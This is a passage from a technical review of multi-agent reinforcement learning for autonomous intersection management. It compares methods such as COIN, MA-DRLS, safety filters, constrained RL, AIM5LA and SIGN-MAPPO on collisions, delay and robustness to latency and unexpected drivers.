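| Independent TD3 | 72.7% | 21.8% | 5.6% | 469 |
| *COIN* without both modules | 67.6% | 22.7% | 9.7% | 510 |
| *COIN* without attention | 81.9% | 11.3% | 6.3% | 450 |
| *COIN* without the pairwise module | 84.7% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 526 |
| *COIN* | 88.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 510 |

Without the two modules, *COIN* had about as many collisions as independent TD3, in which each vehicle learns only from its own critic, so adding a group objective was not enough. A plain central critic did not help PPO in these tests either, and raised its collision rate from 18.0% to 24.4%. With 30 vehicles, a simple central critic probably has too many inputs to learn which vehicles affect one another. Adding either module greatly reduced collisions, and attention reduced them more than the pairwise predictions did.

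Both modules belong to the critic, so the vehicles do not use them while driving. All versions drive with the same kind of small actor network, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond per decision. The drop from 22.7% to 3.9% therefore comes from better training, whereas part of the improvement in MA-GA-DDPG may come from corrections made while the vehicles drive.

*COIN* reports trip length in simulation steps instead of delay. Its completed trips took 9% longer than those of independent TD3, but that average excludes vehicles that crashed, which probably met the most traffic. In the same period, successful vehicles outnumbered failed ones by 68.6 with *COIN* and by 59.6 with independent TD3. Of the methods *COIN* was compared with, CoPO, a PPO-based method that balances a vehicle's own reward with its neighbours', had the lowest collision rate, at 16.4%, and needed 567 steps per trip.

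A collision rate of 3.9% is still about one vehicle in 25, and slightly more vehicles than that left the road. Vehicles can leave the road because the policy steers them, and methods that keep vehicles on fixed paths mostly avoid this failure. The policy also did worse in heavier traffic. Without further training, it succeeded for more than 90% of vehicles when episodes started with fewer than 24 vehicles, but for only 84% when they started with 36.

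## Adding safety checks and constraints to a learned policy

Better training reduced *COIN*'s collision rate to 3.9% of vehicles, but a larger collision penalty would probably not have reduced it to zero. Under any finite penalty, some collision risk is small enough to be worth taking. Under the MAPS rewards, for example, a 1 in 70 risk is worth taking to save a second. Policies also misjudge risk because they learn it from the crashes they happen to have in training. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, add that learned policies get worse on unfamiliar road layouts and when they move from a simulator to real vehicles. They want a safeguard that works however badly the policy generalises.

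A designer can let the network choose only the crossing order, check each action before the vehicle executes it, or train the policy under an explicit limit on risk.

### Learning the order and computing the times

*Leveraging Multiagent Learning for Automated Vehicles Scheduling at Nonsignalized Intersections* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents MA-DRLS, in which each agent is an intersection, not a vehicle. A car reports its speed and arrival time when it enters the last 80 metres before the crossing area. Every two seconds, a deep Q-network ranks the waiting cars, at most one from each of eight lanes, so it chooses among up to $8! = 40{,}320$ orders. An ordinary algorithm then takes the cars in that order and gives each one the earliest entry time that it can physically meet, that keeps it 2 seconds behind the previous car in its lane, and that never puts two cars on the same tile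 of the crossing area at once.

The crossing area has 16 tiles, each 12.5 metres wide, and cars cross it at constant speed. At 12.5 metres per second, a car spends one second on each tile of a straight path. Suppose a car from lane 4 enters at time 0 and shares its fourth tile with a car from lane 8, for which it is the first tile. The lane 4 car occupies the tile from 3 to 4 seconds. If the other car enters at time $x$, it occupies the tile from $x$ to $x+1$, so the two stay apart if

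$$|x - 3| \ge 1.$$

A lane 8 car that could arrive at 2.5 seconds must therefore wait until 4 seconds to enter, a delay of 1.5 seconds. If the network had ranked it first, it would have entered without delay and the lane 4 car would have been delayed by only 0.5 seconds. Both orders are safe, but ranking the lane 4 car first causes three times as much delay.

The guarantee holds for any order the network chooses, as long as cars keep to their entry times and crossing speed and receive the manager's messages. The formula treats each car as a point, so the tiles must be large enough to allow for the car's length.

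MA-DRLS learns an order for the cars and passes it to an algorithm that sets their crossing times. In a simulated network of four intersections, average waits were mostly below 30 seconds under MA-DRLS, compared with 60 to 80 seconds in almost every setting under learned traffic signals. Waits were only slightly longer, and still mostly below 30 seconds, when the algorithm received the cars in random order, so most of the time saved came from the algorithm rather than the learned order. The learned order did increase throughput, and at a single intersection its advantage over a random order grew with traffic.

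*Reinforcement Learning Aided Sequential Optimization for Unsignalized Intersection Management of Robot Traffic* (Hoysal G and Tallapragada, 2024) divides the work in the same way for warehouse robots, but also optimises how each robot accelerates. Every six seconds, a small network trained with a variant of MADDPG gives each waiting robot a precedence number. A solver then plans one robot at a time in that order, keeping the trajectories it has already planned fixed. With the best possible order, this sequential planning came within about 2% of the joint optimum on average, in cases with up to six robots.

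The solver has to satisfy two safety constraints. For two robots in lanes that cross, it applies the either-or condition of optimisation-based scheduling to the whole intersection, so one robot must leave before the other enters. If robot $i$ follows robot $j$ in the same lane, their front ends must satisfy

$$x_j - x_i \ge L_j + \max\left(0, \frac{v_i^2 - v_j^2}{2B}\right),$$

where $L_j$ is the length of the robot in front and $B$ the maximum braking. The follower can then stop in time even if the leader brakes fully. With $B = 2$ m/s², a follower at 1.5 metres per second behind a leader at 0.5 needs a gap of half a metre.

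A robot without a planned crossing must also stay slow enough to stop before the entrance. A quarter of a metre away, its speed can be at most 1 metre per second. If the solver cannot fit a robot in, the robot waits for the next round, so a safe plan always exists. Hoysal G and Tallapragada prove that robots which arrive in a safe state never collide, assuming that they follow their plans exactly and that messages are instant and error-free. To allow for imperfect tracking, they add twice the largest position error to each robot's length. Throughput fell as this buffer grew, but only slightly for small buffers.

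The learned order reduced average crossing times by up to 60% compared with first-come-first-served. Over a considerable range of traffic levels, it also reduced priority-weighted crossing times by about 20% compared with every heuristic tested, but the heuristics did better in very light traffic. First-come-first-served plans each robot on arrival, but the other heuristics used the same solver in the same rounds as the learned order, so the order alone explains the gain over them.

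The first constraint causes more delay than a conflict-point rule would, because two robots cannot share the intersection even if their paths meet only in one corner. The intersection is 2.8 metres wide and a robot is 0.75 metres long, so a robot going straight at 1.5 metres per second blocks every crossing lane for about 2.4 seconds.

### Checking each action before the vehicle executes it

When a policy controls acceleration directly, a filter can check every action. Suppose cars A and B are approaching the same conflict area at 10 metres per second, with A 30 metres away and B 34 metres away. The area is 4 metres long and each car is 5 metres long, so a car travels 9 metres between entering and clearing it. The policy outputs zero acceleration for both cars.

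1. The filter predicts when each car will occupy the area: A from 3.0 to 3.9 seconds from now, and B from 3.4 to 4.3.
2. It compares the two intervals and finds an overlap from 3.4 to 3.9 seconds.
3. It gives priority to A, which arrives first, and leaves A's action unchanged.
4. It holds B back until 4.4 seconds, half a second after A has left. Steady braking at about 1.03 m/s² is enough, since $10 \times 4.4 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.03 \times 4.4^2 \approx 34$.

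B enters one second late, at about 5.5 m/s. If it then accelerates at 2 m/s² back to its original speed, its total delay is about 1.5 seconds.

The filter could also wait until the last moment when B can still stop. With maximum braking of 5 m/s², B needs 10 metres to stop, so it could drive on for 2.4 seconds and then brake hard. It would stop at the edge of the area at 4.4 seconds, when it may enter, but its total delay would be 3.5 seconds because it has to accelerate from zero. Intervening early saves time in this example, but the filter then also overrules some actions that would have turned out to be safe.

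Both cars must agree on which goes first. If each gives way to the other, both stop, and if each assumes it is first, they collide. SIGN-MAPPO's rule for changing "go" to "stop" is a simple safety filter. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management*, instead build a filter for the intersection's coordination system from a formal specification of safety.

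Many filters choose the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. A control barrier function (CBF) is a common way to define "safe" for this purpose. It assigns each state $x$ a safety margin $h(x)$, such as the distance in metres to a conflict area that another car occupies, and limits how fast that margin may shrink. In a simple form, the filter solves

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\, h(x_t),$$

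where $u_\pi$ is the proposed action and $\eta$ the share of the margin that the car may use up in one step.

This condition is weak because it covers only one step. For example, with $\eta = 0.1$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, a car moving at 10 m/s with 10 metres left may hold its speed, since the condition allows the margin to shrink to 9 metres. In the next step the margin may shrink by only 0.9 metres, but the car travels about 0.98 metres even at full braking of 5 m/s². The filter then has no valid action, and the car can no longer stop in time.

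Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee's filter, published in November 2026, avoids this by looking further ahead. Its margin is the smallest distance that would occur if every vehicle immediately braked to a standstill along its route. As long as that manoeuvre is safe, braking remains a valid action at the next step. In simulations of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented every collision of policies that were unsafe on their own. Earlier filters had collisions, lost their guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. In recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'. This shows that filtered driving can be fast, but the comparison doesn't measure how much time the filter itself adds.

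The proof assumes that vehicles move exactly as a simplified model predicts, that all of them cooperate, and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. It covers only the moments when the controller updates, not the time in between. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) criticised guarantees in this field more generally for resting on idealised models that do not easily accommodate the randomness of real systems.

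A filter can allow for late information, but the car loses time as a result. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a filter for one of two cars at an uncontrolled intersection, where the other car may brake or accelerate in any way. As the delay in observing the other car grew in half-second steps, the filter intervened earlier and for longer. It always assumed the worst case, even when that did not happen. At 10 metres per second, the other car travels 5 metres during each half-second of delay, before allowing for any change of speed.

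A filter also constrains only the vehicles it controls. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* that their filtered car never caused a collision, but this does not rule out collisions caused by other vehicles.

### How frequent overruling affects learning

In the two-car example, the policy proposed that B hold its speed, but the filter made B brake, and B crossed safely. If the training program credits that outcome to the proposed action, holding speed seems as good as braking, so the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions. It may appear to drive well throughout training but crash once the filter is off.

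An off-policy method can store the executed action instead, as MA-GA-DDPG does. But if the filter works, the buffer then contains no crashes, and the critic has to extrapolate the value of the actions that the filter blocks. A small penalty for each intervention discourages the policy from choosing those actions. Under the MAPS rewards, a penalty of 1 point would make voluntary braking score slightly higher than forced braking. A penalty much larger than the 5 points deducted for each step of waiting could train a vehicle to stop far from the intersection, where the filter never intervenes.

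*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses the barrier condition as a reward. An action that satisfies the condition receives no penalty, and one that violates it receives a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum. The policy can therefore learn from a dangerous action before any crash. At a simulated four-way intersection, Xu and Alrifaee compared this reward with two conventional ones, one based on distance and the other partly on time to collision. They gave each policy a point for every vehicle that reached its exit, and deducted a point for every collision and a further amount for uncomfortable driving. The barrier-based reward produced the highest scores and was less sensitive to tuning.

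Filtering during training can also help the learner, because less training time goes to runs that end in a crash. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) reports that multi-agent training with a filter produced more stable policies than training without one. In light and moderate traffic, the vehicles had no crashes and comparable average speeds. The study tested lane changes, where a blocked vehicle can usually keep moving in its lane, so a filter may cause more delay at an intersection.

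### Training under a limit on risk

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a separate cost. If $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected total cost, the aim is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

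The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training finds the penalty that produces it. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier, $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \lambda + \beta (J_C - d)\big)$, where $\beta$ is a step size. Suppose $J_C$ is the average number of collisions per episode and the limit $d$ is 0.01. With $\lambda = 300$, the collision penalty is the same as in MAPS. If $\beta = 1{,}000$, the multiplier rises to 340 when 5% of episodes have a collision and falls to 295 when only 0.5% do.

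The limit applies to an average, so it allows some crashes. In an experiment with three vehicles at an intersection, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) set the cost of a collision at 50 and the limit at 5. If nothing else adds to the cost, that allows a crash in one run out of ten. Two constrained methods kept the cost around the limit, while PPO ended at 30, which on the same assumption means six crashes in ten runs. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) notes that constrained methods have difficulty enforcing hard limits. Setting $d$ to zero does not solve this, because the multiplier then rises after crashes and never falls. As with a very large fixed penalty, the vehicles could end up standing still.

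*Centralized Cooperation for Connected Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents SafeR-ADAIM, which adds a constraint to a central intersection controller for lanes from which vehicles may turn in any direction. Like TRPO, SafeR-ADAIM limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. It also switches to a safer way of updating when it identifies an update that could lead to dangerous situations. In simulation, its mean collision rate was 0%, compared with up to 35.01% for reinforcement-learning methods that ignored safety. Zhao and colleagues also report better traffic efficiency than a controller based on model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan. Even 1,000 simulated episodes without a collision would still be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

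Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, compared several constrained and unconstrained methods in the same simulator. They controlled only one vehicle, among up to ten simulated drivers who yielded according to priority rules, so the study does not test coordination between learners. Their method, ARSAC, extends SAC with two extra critics that estimate future risk from predicted overlaps between the cars' enlarged outlines, and it uses the higher estimate. Training uses a Lagrangian multiplier to keep that risk below a limit. If an action's estimated risk still exceeds the limit, the program adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps before the car executes it. The networks also use attention to weigh the surrounding vehicles.

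The table shows averages over left turns, right turns and straight crossings, with 500 test episodes for each. Leaving the road counts as a collision. The SAC and PPO versions had an extra reward for keeping a safe distance.

| Method | Collisions | Arrived | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (constrained, on-policy) | 25.9% | 73.9% | 0.1% | 10.7 m/s |
| PPO | 20.9% | 78.9% | 0.3% | 9.9 m/s |
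| SAC | 13.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% | 9.6 m/s |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 12.6% | 85.7% | 1.7% | 9.3 m/s |
| ARSAC | 1.6% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 8.4 m/s |

The constraint alone helped little. SAC-Lagrangian's collision rate was only 1.1 percentage points lower than SAC's, well within the variation between training runs, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) did worse than PPO. CPO and PPO are both on-policy and may have needed more than the 10,000 training episodes each method had. ARSAC was much safer, although it still crashed in about one run in 60. It also drove 12% more slowly than SAC, adding about 1.5 seconds per 100 metres. Some of SAC's higher speed came from driving that ended in crashes, so safe driving itself probably adds less delay than this.

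A constraint on training does not guarantee that an individual action is safe. It needs no exact model of the vehicle on the road and no messages beyond those the policy already uses, but the limit applies only to traffic like that in training. ARSAC's final adjustment checks individual actions but relies on learned estimates of risk, so it cannot guarantee safety either.

### Separating crossing decisions from tracking

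Zhang and colleagues, whose coordination-graph method appeared in August 2025, give the crossing decision and the driving to separate programs. Each vehicle first learns, from 30,000 recorded samples, how good it is to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. On the road, vehicles whose paths may cross add a value for each pair of actions, the difference between their predicted distances to their targets:

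$$Q_{ij}(a^i, a^j) = |D_i - D_j|.$$

If two cars are both 20 metres from their targets and both go, each might be 15 metres away at the next decision, giving a pair value of 0. If one goes and the other slows down, the distances might be 15 and 18, giving a pair value of 3. The formula therefore favours letting one car go first, usually the one already ahead. The agreed actions become target speeds for a second learned controller, which handles steering and acceleration.

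Zhang and colleagues compared this with vehicles that used the same learned policies but ignored the pair values. The first two tests had 1,000 runs each and the third had 100.

| Junction | Collisions, separate decisions | Collisions, coordinated | Average time, separate | Average time, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 22.8% | 0% | 8.8 s | 7.4 s |
| T-junction with more left turns | 27.2% | 0% | 8.9 s | 8.1 s |
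| Four-way intersection | 26% | 0% | 11.9 s | 11.0 s |

Coordination eliminated all observed collisions and cut travel time by 7% to 16%. The upper limits on the collision rate are 0.3% for each T-junction and 3% for the four-way intersection. However, the pair value is only a preference, so it does not rule out unsafe pairs of actions. The method also assumes that vehicles know their neighbours' positions and speeds, that they agree before they have to act, and that the second controller reaches the target speed in time.

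### Whether the check does the safety work

One objection to these results is that the checks, not the learned policy, prevent the collisions. This is true by design for MA-DRLS and the warehouse robots, so their learned policies should be judged on delay alone. The objection also applies to the coordination-graph method, because the pair value that removed the collisions is a formula Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand.

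The study by Leng and colleagues gives some evidence against the objection. They tested plain SAC with and without its two main additions, the safety module (risk critics, constraint and action adjustment) and attention:

| Version | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 15.2% | 9.4 m/s |
| With the safety module | 7.6% | 8.9 m/s |
| With attention | 4.3% | 8.5 m/s |
| With both | 1.6% | 8.4 m/s |

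Attention alone prevented more collisions than the safety module alone. Adding the safety module to attention prevented more than half of the remaining collisions. Leng and colleagues suggest that attention also makes the risk estimates more accurate, in which case the two parts are not independent.

The quality of the policy matters even under a perfect filter, because every intervention can add delay. It matters more when a message is late or a vehicle brakes less well than expected, since the filter may then fail to intervene. Researchers can separate the effects of the policy and the filter by testing the policy without the filter, and the filter with a simple fixed rule in place of the policy. Xu, Zhou and colleagues ran the second kind of test with a random crossing order, which showed that the learned order accounted for only a small part of the reduction in waiting time.

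## Testing against delayed messages, tracking errors and unexpected drivers

A safety filter predicts where each vehicle will be, and the prediction can be wrong if a message is late or a vehicle brakes badly. An execution deviation is any difference between what a vehicle does and what it was instructed to do or what other vehicles predicted it would do. The table lists the main kinds of deviation to test, with an example of each for a car travelling at 10 metres per second.

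| Deviation | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late message | A position report arrives 0.2 s late | Receivers place the car 2 m behind its true position |
| Lost messages | Five reports in a row fail, at ten per second | The last report is at least 0.5 s, or 5 m, out of date |
| Position error | The car's estimate of its own position is 1 m off | It arrives 0.1 s early or late, or a full second at walking pace (1 m/s) |
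| Imperfect speed tracking | The car drives 5% too slowly for 100 m | It arrives about 0.5 s late |
| Weak brakes | The car brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 | It needs 20 m to stop instead of 10 |
| Unexpected driver | A driver waiting 10 m from the conflict point sets off at 3 m/s² | The car reaches the point 2.6 s later |

Some of these errors shrink by themselves. The next message replaces an old position, and a car that checks its speed ten times a second can make up lost time. Weak brakes are worse because the car may detect the fault only when it needs to stop. If it starts braking 10 metres before the conflict area and the brakes deliver half the expected force, it enters the area at about 7 metres per second.

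### What a time buffer costs

The usual protection is a buffer, an extra gap between vehicles. If vehicles using a conflict point must be $h$ seconds apart and the designer adds a buffer of $b$ seconds, the number that can pass per hour is

$$\frac{3600}{h + b}.$$

With 2 seconds between vehicles, 1,800 can pass per hour. An extra second cuts that to 1,200, a loss of one third.

Longer gaps between vehicles increase delay even when traffic stays below capacity. If 1,000 vehicles per hour arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 1.25 seconds with 2-second gaps and 7.5 seconds with 3-second gaps. At 1,300 vehicles per hour, traffic is still below capacity with 2-second gaps, but with 3-second gaps the queue grows for as long as the traffic lasts.

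The buffer has to cover the errors of two vehicles, since the first may leave late and the second may arrive early. A 1-second buffer is enough if no vehicle is ever more than half a second off its schedule, but real errors rarely have such a firm limit. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, about 0.9% of successive pairs use up the whole buffer, or 11 pairs per hour at full capacity. Not all of these pairs would crash, because the vehicles may still have time to brake. A 1.5-second buffer reduces this to about one pair every five hours, but also lowers capacity to about 1,030 vehicles per hour.

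No reasonable buffer covers a complete brake failure, so other vehicles must be warned and stay out of the way. If the faulty car is 30 metres from the conflict area and travelling at 10 metres per second, it arrives in three seconds. Another car at the same speed needs two seconds to stop at full braking, which leaves at most one second for the warning and the reaction.

### Delay in the radio, the sensors and the brakes

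The radio usually causes only a small part of the total delay. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments*, put the radio delay at about 1 millisecond in good conditions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for sensors and 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for the engine and brakes to respond. They estimated the total at 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, during which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 4 to 8 metres.

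Delay breaks the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Two cars with the same position and speed have different futures if one has already received a command to brake that has not yet taken effect. Chen and colleagues therefore add the pending commands to the state. With a delay of $k$ steps, it becomes

$$x_t = (s_t, a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+k-1}),$$

where $a_t$ to $a_{t+k-1}$ are the commands the vehicle has chosen but not yet carried out. For example, a vehicle that decides every 0.2 seconds with a delay of 0.8 seconds has four pending commands. They prove that this larger problem without delay is equivalent to the original one with delay, so ordinary learning algorithms can solve it.

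They tested the idea with MADDPG and four cars, one from each direction, all turning left. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, ordinary MADDPG succeeded in less than 40% of runs. The version that included pending commands in its input learned to cross without crashes at both 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. However, the larger input makes learning harder, and in one of their other tasks this version did slightly worse than ordinary MADDPG when the delay was short. The method also requires a known delay. Each car's policy receives only its own pending commands, so it still has to predict those of the other cars.

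### AIM5LA: learning to allow for network latency

AIM5LA, which Guillen-Perez and Cano published in 2022, deals with delay in the radio network. It extends adv.RAIM, the central TD3 controller that had collisions once its designers simulated 5G delays. Each control cycle lasts 250 milliseconds:

1. The coordinator broadcasts a message with the current time.
2. Each vehicle waits for a random period of up to 50 milliseconds, so that the replies do not all compete for the channel, and then sends its position, speed and route. The coordinator accepts replies for 100 milliseconds.
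3. The coordinator has 75 milliseconds to calculate a speed for each vehicle.
4. It has another 75 milliseconds to send out the speeds.

The replies also provide a measure of latency, the time a message spends in the network. If a reply arrives 42 milliseconds after the broadcast and the vehicle waited 30 milliseconds before sending it, the two messages spent 12 milliseconds in the network, or 6 each. AIM5LA's policy receives the vehicle's last latency, a forecast of its next one, and a summary of the other vehicles' latencies. A neural network makes the forecast from the last ten measurements and the number of vehicles.

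Guillen-Perez and Cano added these inputs one at a time and tested each version on the grid of 100 intersections:

| Version | Collisions | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|
| adv.RAIM | 49.9 | 5.1 s |
| With the vehicle's own last latency | 32.0 | 4.1 s |
| With the forecast as well | 3.2 | 4.9 s |
| AIM5LA, with the other vehicles' latencies as well | 0 | 5.4 s |

The collision figures have no stated denominator, but they come from versions tested in the same traffic, and each test run covered 14 simulated hours. A hand-written method that allows for the round-trip delay had 27.1 collisions. Preventing all of these collisions added at most about a second of delay per vehicle, which is within the variation between runs.

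The size of the effect is surprising. Average latency rose from 1.5 with one vehicle to 15.6 with 256. The study gives no unit, but these are presumably milliseconds, and a car at 10 metres per second travels only 16 centimetres in 15.6 milliseconds. One possible explanation is that the traffic simulator advanced in quarter-second steps, so a command that just missed a step might have taken effect a whole step late, after the car had travelled another 2.5 metres. In that case the test exaggerates the danger of 5G latency, but it still shows that a policy can learn to handle commands that sometimes arrive a cycle late.

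### How SIGN-MAPPO reaches a decision

AIM5LA needs a central coordinator and assumes that every vehicle is connected. SIGN-MAPPO, the method of Fan and colleagues, has neither requirement. A connected vehicle decides for itself whether to stop or go once it is the closest vehicle to the stop line in its lane. Until then, it follows the car in front, which may be human-driven. Within the last 55 metres before the stop line, the leading vehicle makes this decision ten times a second:

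1. The vehicle builds a graph of the traffic from the latest record it has of each other vehicle. The graph includes up to three vehicles per lane and links those whose routes cross.
2. For each human-driven car, a small network reads its recent movements. It estimates the probability that the car is about to move, that it will enter the conflict area within a second, and that its driver is aggressive.
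3. A second network uses attention to weigh the linked vehicles and chooses "stop" or "go".
4. The vehicle broadcasts this choice, with the time, to the other vehicles that are deciding.
5. An arbitration rule in each vehicle confirms the choice or changes "go" to "stop".

The arbitration rule ranks all the vehicles that want to go by a priority score,

$$P = 0.4\,w + 0.3\,q + 0.2\,g + 0.1\,c,$$

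where $w$ is the time the vehicle has waited, $q$ the number of vehicles on its approach, and $c$ its closeness to the stop line, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The term $g$ equals $n/(n+n')$, where $n$ is the number of vehicles on its own approach and $n'$ the number on the busiest conflicting one. The rule works down the list and accepts each request that does not conflict with one it has already accepted. It then checks for human-driven cars that might be in the same place at the same time.

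Each vehicle applies this rule to its own records, so two vehicles can reach different results. Suppose cars A and B are waiting at their stop lines on crossing routes. A has waited longer ($w = 0.5$, against 0.2 for B), but its approach has four vehicles and B's has six. If ten vehicles count as $q = 1$, A's score is 0.50 and B's is 0.48, so A should go first. But if B has not yet received a message from the last car behind A, it counts only three vehicles on A's approach. B then calculates 0.46 for A and 0.49 for itself, and both cars go. They can still correct the mistake a tenth of a second later, unless both have already passed the stop line.

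Fan and colleagues trained the policy with MAPPO for 300 episodes. Their critic evaluates each vehicle's own graph instead of the global state, which the usual MAPPO critic uses. Training is centralized only in that all the vehicles' experience updates the same networks.

Training also has to account for overruled decisions, because the algorithm credits each outcome to the policy's original choice even if arbitration changed it. The reward therefore includes a penalty for each overruled "go". Early in training, an extra term teaches the policy to imitate the arbitration rule. Arbitration changed about 40% of choices at first and still changed 20% to 25% at the end.

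### The comparison with six other controllers

The main test in SUMO had 45 episodes, each with 90 vehicles and a time limit of ten minutes. Half the vehicles were connected. Equal numbers of the human drivers were hesitant, normal and aggressive.

Three of the other controllers also use learning. The Mixed-Traffic Controller is a published method that Fan and colleagues retrained for this intersection. MLP-MAPPO replaces the graph networks with plain ones and leaves out both kinds of intention. Attn-MAPPO uses attention without the graph. Conflict-TTC is a hand-written rule that stops the lower-priority vehicle when two arrival times are too close. The remaining two are first-come-first-served and All-Go, which tells every connected vehicle at the front of its lane to go.

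The published crossing times cover only vehicles that finished. The last column counts each unfinished trip as 300 seconds, the same penalty as in the earlier example.

| Controller | Completed | Vehicles in collisions | Average time, finished trips | Average time, all trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN-MAPPO | 97.53% | 0.10% | 35.28 s | 42 s |
| Mixed-Traffic Controller | 92.56% | 0.00% | 52.89 s | 71 s |
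| First-come-first-served | 92.30% | 1.17% | 58.18 s | 77 s |
| Conflict-TTC | 100.00% | 0.20% | 97.47 s | 97 s |
| MLP-MAPPO | 74.64% | 3.89% | 31.13 s | 99 s |
| Attn-MAPPO | 73.04% | 6.68% | 30.00 s | 103 s |
| All-Go | 70.02% | 6.56% | 30.37 s | 111 s |

The three controllers with the shortest published times become the three slowest. SIGN-MAPPO has the lowest average with any penalty from 51 to 600 seconds, so its lead does not depend on the choice of 300.

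All-Go sends every vehicle through, but this does not save time. About 30% of its vehicles never finished, although fewer than 7% collided. At least 23% were therefore stuck without having hit anything, probably because vehicles inside the intersection blocked one another. Attn-MAPPO did hardly better than All-Go, so its training was almost no use at this intersection.

The test was too small to measure low collision rates precisely. SIGN-MAPPO's 0.10% is four of 4,050 vehicles, or two crashes if each involved two vehicles. If those crashes happened in different episodes, 4.4% of episodes had a crash, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 15%. SIGN-MAPPO's collision rate therefore cannot be distinguished from that of the Mixed-Traffic Controller, which had no collisions, or Conflict-TTC, in which about eight vehicles collided. All three were clearly safer than first-come-first-served, in which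 47 vehicles collided, and All-Go, in which 266 did.

### Which parts of SIGN-MAPPO matter

Fan and colleagues removed two parts of the system, one at a time. Without the exchange of intended decisions, the completion rate fell from 97.53% to 90.77% and the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 1.22% (about 49 vehicles). The average trip time barely changed, at 35.85 seconds, but it covers only the vehicles that finished.

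One test compared results with and without the prediction of human behaviour, in traffic where 65% of the human drivers were hesitant. Without prediction, every vehicle still finished, but the average time rose from 43.90 to 49.88 seconds and the collision rate from 0.09% to 0.34%. The share of the policy's choices that arbitration changed rose from 35% to 50%. Prediction thus mainly saved time, because the policy less often chose a crossing that the arbitration rule then blocked.

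The predictor makes many mistakes. It recognised only 66% of the aggressive drivers. In a separate test it predicted 144 of 162 entries into the conflict area, but its reported accuracy implies about 173 false alarms among the 658 cases where no car entered. More than half of its warnings were therefore false, and each false warning can make a vehicle wait unnecessarily.

The experiments don't test All-Go with the arbitration rule. That comparison would show how much of the safety comes from the rule alone. The rule ranks requests and checks for conflicts and human-driven cars, so it might prevent most collisions whichever policy it is used with.

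### Late and lost messages

Fan and colleagues next delayed the vehicles' position and speed records by 30 to 180 milliseconds, and in a separate test dropped 10% to 50% of them. They compared each episode with one that had the same traffic but perfect messages. Trips took longer by about one to two standard deviations of the normal variation between episodes, while completion and collisions changed little. Fan and colleagues do not give the increase in seconds.

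They then applied the same delays and losses to the messages about intended decisions, while keeping a small delay and loss in the position records. This had even less effect. A vehicle that misses an intention can still infer a lot from the sender's position and speed, but an old position affects every later calculation.

The small change in collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because Fan and colleagues report it only in standard deviations. Collisions are so rare that the standard deviation is large compared with the average. If the main test had one two-car crash in each of two episodes, its average collision rate was 0.10% and its standard deviation about 0.46 percentage points. Doubling the rate would then raise it by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. For the intention messages, Fan and colleagues report changes of up to about a third of a standard deviation,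 which could mean a rise from 0.10% to 0.25%.

The simulated losses were also mild in that each message was lost independently. With half of all messages lost this way, a record is on average only a tenth of a second older than it would otherwise be, and the chance of losing ten in a row is about one in a thousand. But a faulty transmitter or a blocked signal could stop a vehicle's messages for several seconds. The longest delay, 180 milliseconds, is less than half of the lowest total delay that Chen and colleagues estimate once sensors and brakes are included.

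### Drivers who do something unexpected

In their last set of tests, Fan and colleagues kept the trained policy fixed and ran it in ten scenarios with changed traffic. Every vehicle finished in all ten. The table shows seven of them.

| Scenario | Vehicles in collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0% | 21.9 s |
| 25% connected vehicles | 0% | 23.7 s |
| 75% connected vehicles | 0.27% | 18.2 s |
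| Mostly hesitant human drivers | 0.18% | 23.8 s |
| Mostly aggressive human drivers | 0.36% | 19.7 s |
| High demand | 0.10% | 44.7 s |
| High demand, mostly aggressive drivers, abrupt manoeuvres | 8.42% | 43.1 s |

In the last scenario, one human driver did something abrupt every 12 to 22 seconds, such as accelerating suddenly, making an emergency stop, forcing a lane change, or setting off and then braking. The collision rate rose from 0.10% to 8.42%, which is between seven and eight vehicles per episode, or nearly four crashes if each involved two vehicles. About 35 such manoeuvres fit into a ten-minute episode, so at least one in nine may have led to a crash.

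Aggressive drivers alone did not have this effect, perhaps because an aggressive driver is still predictable. The abrupt manoeuvres came after the vehicles had made their predictions. Average times hardly changed, so the policy did not become more cautious when its predictions started to fail.

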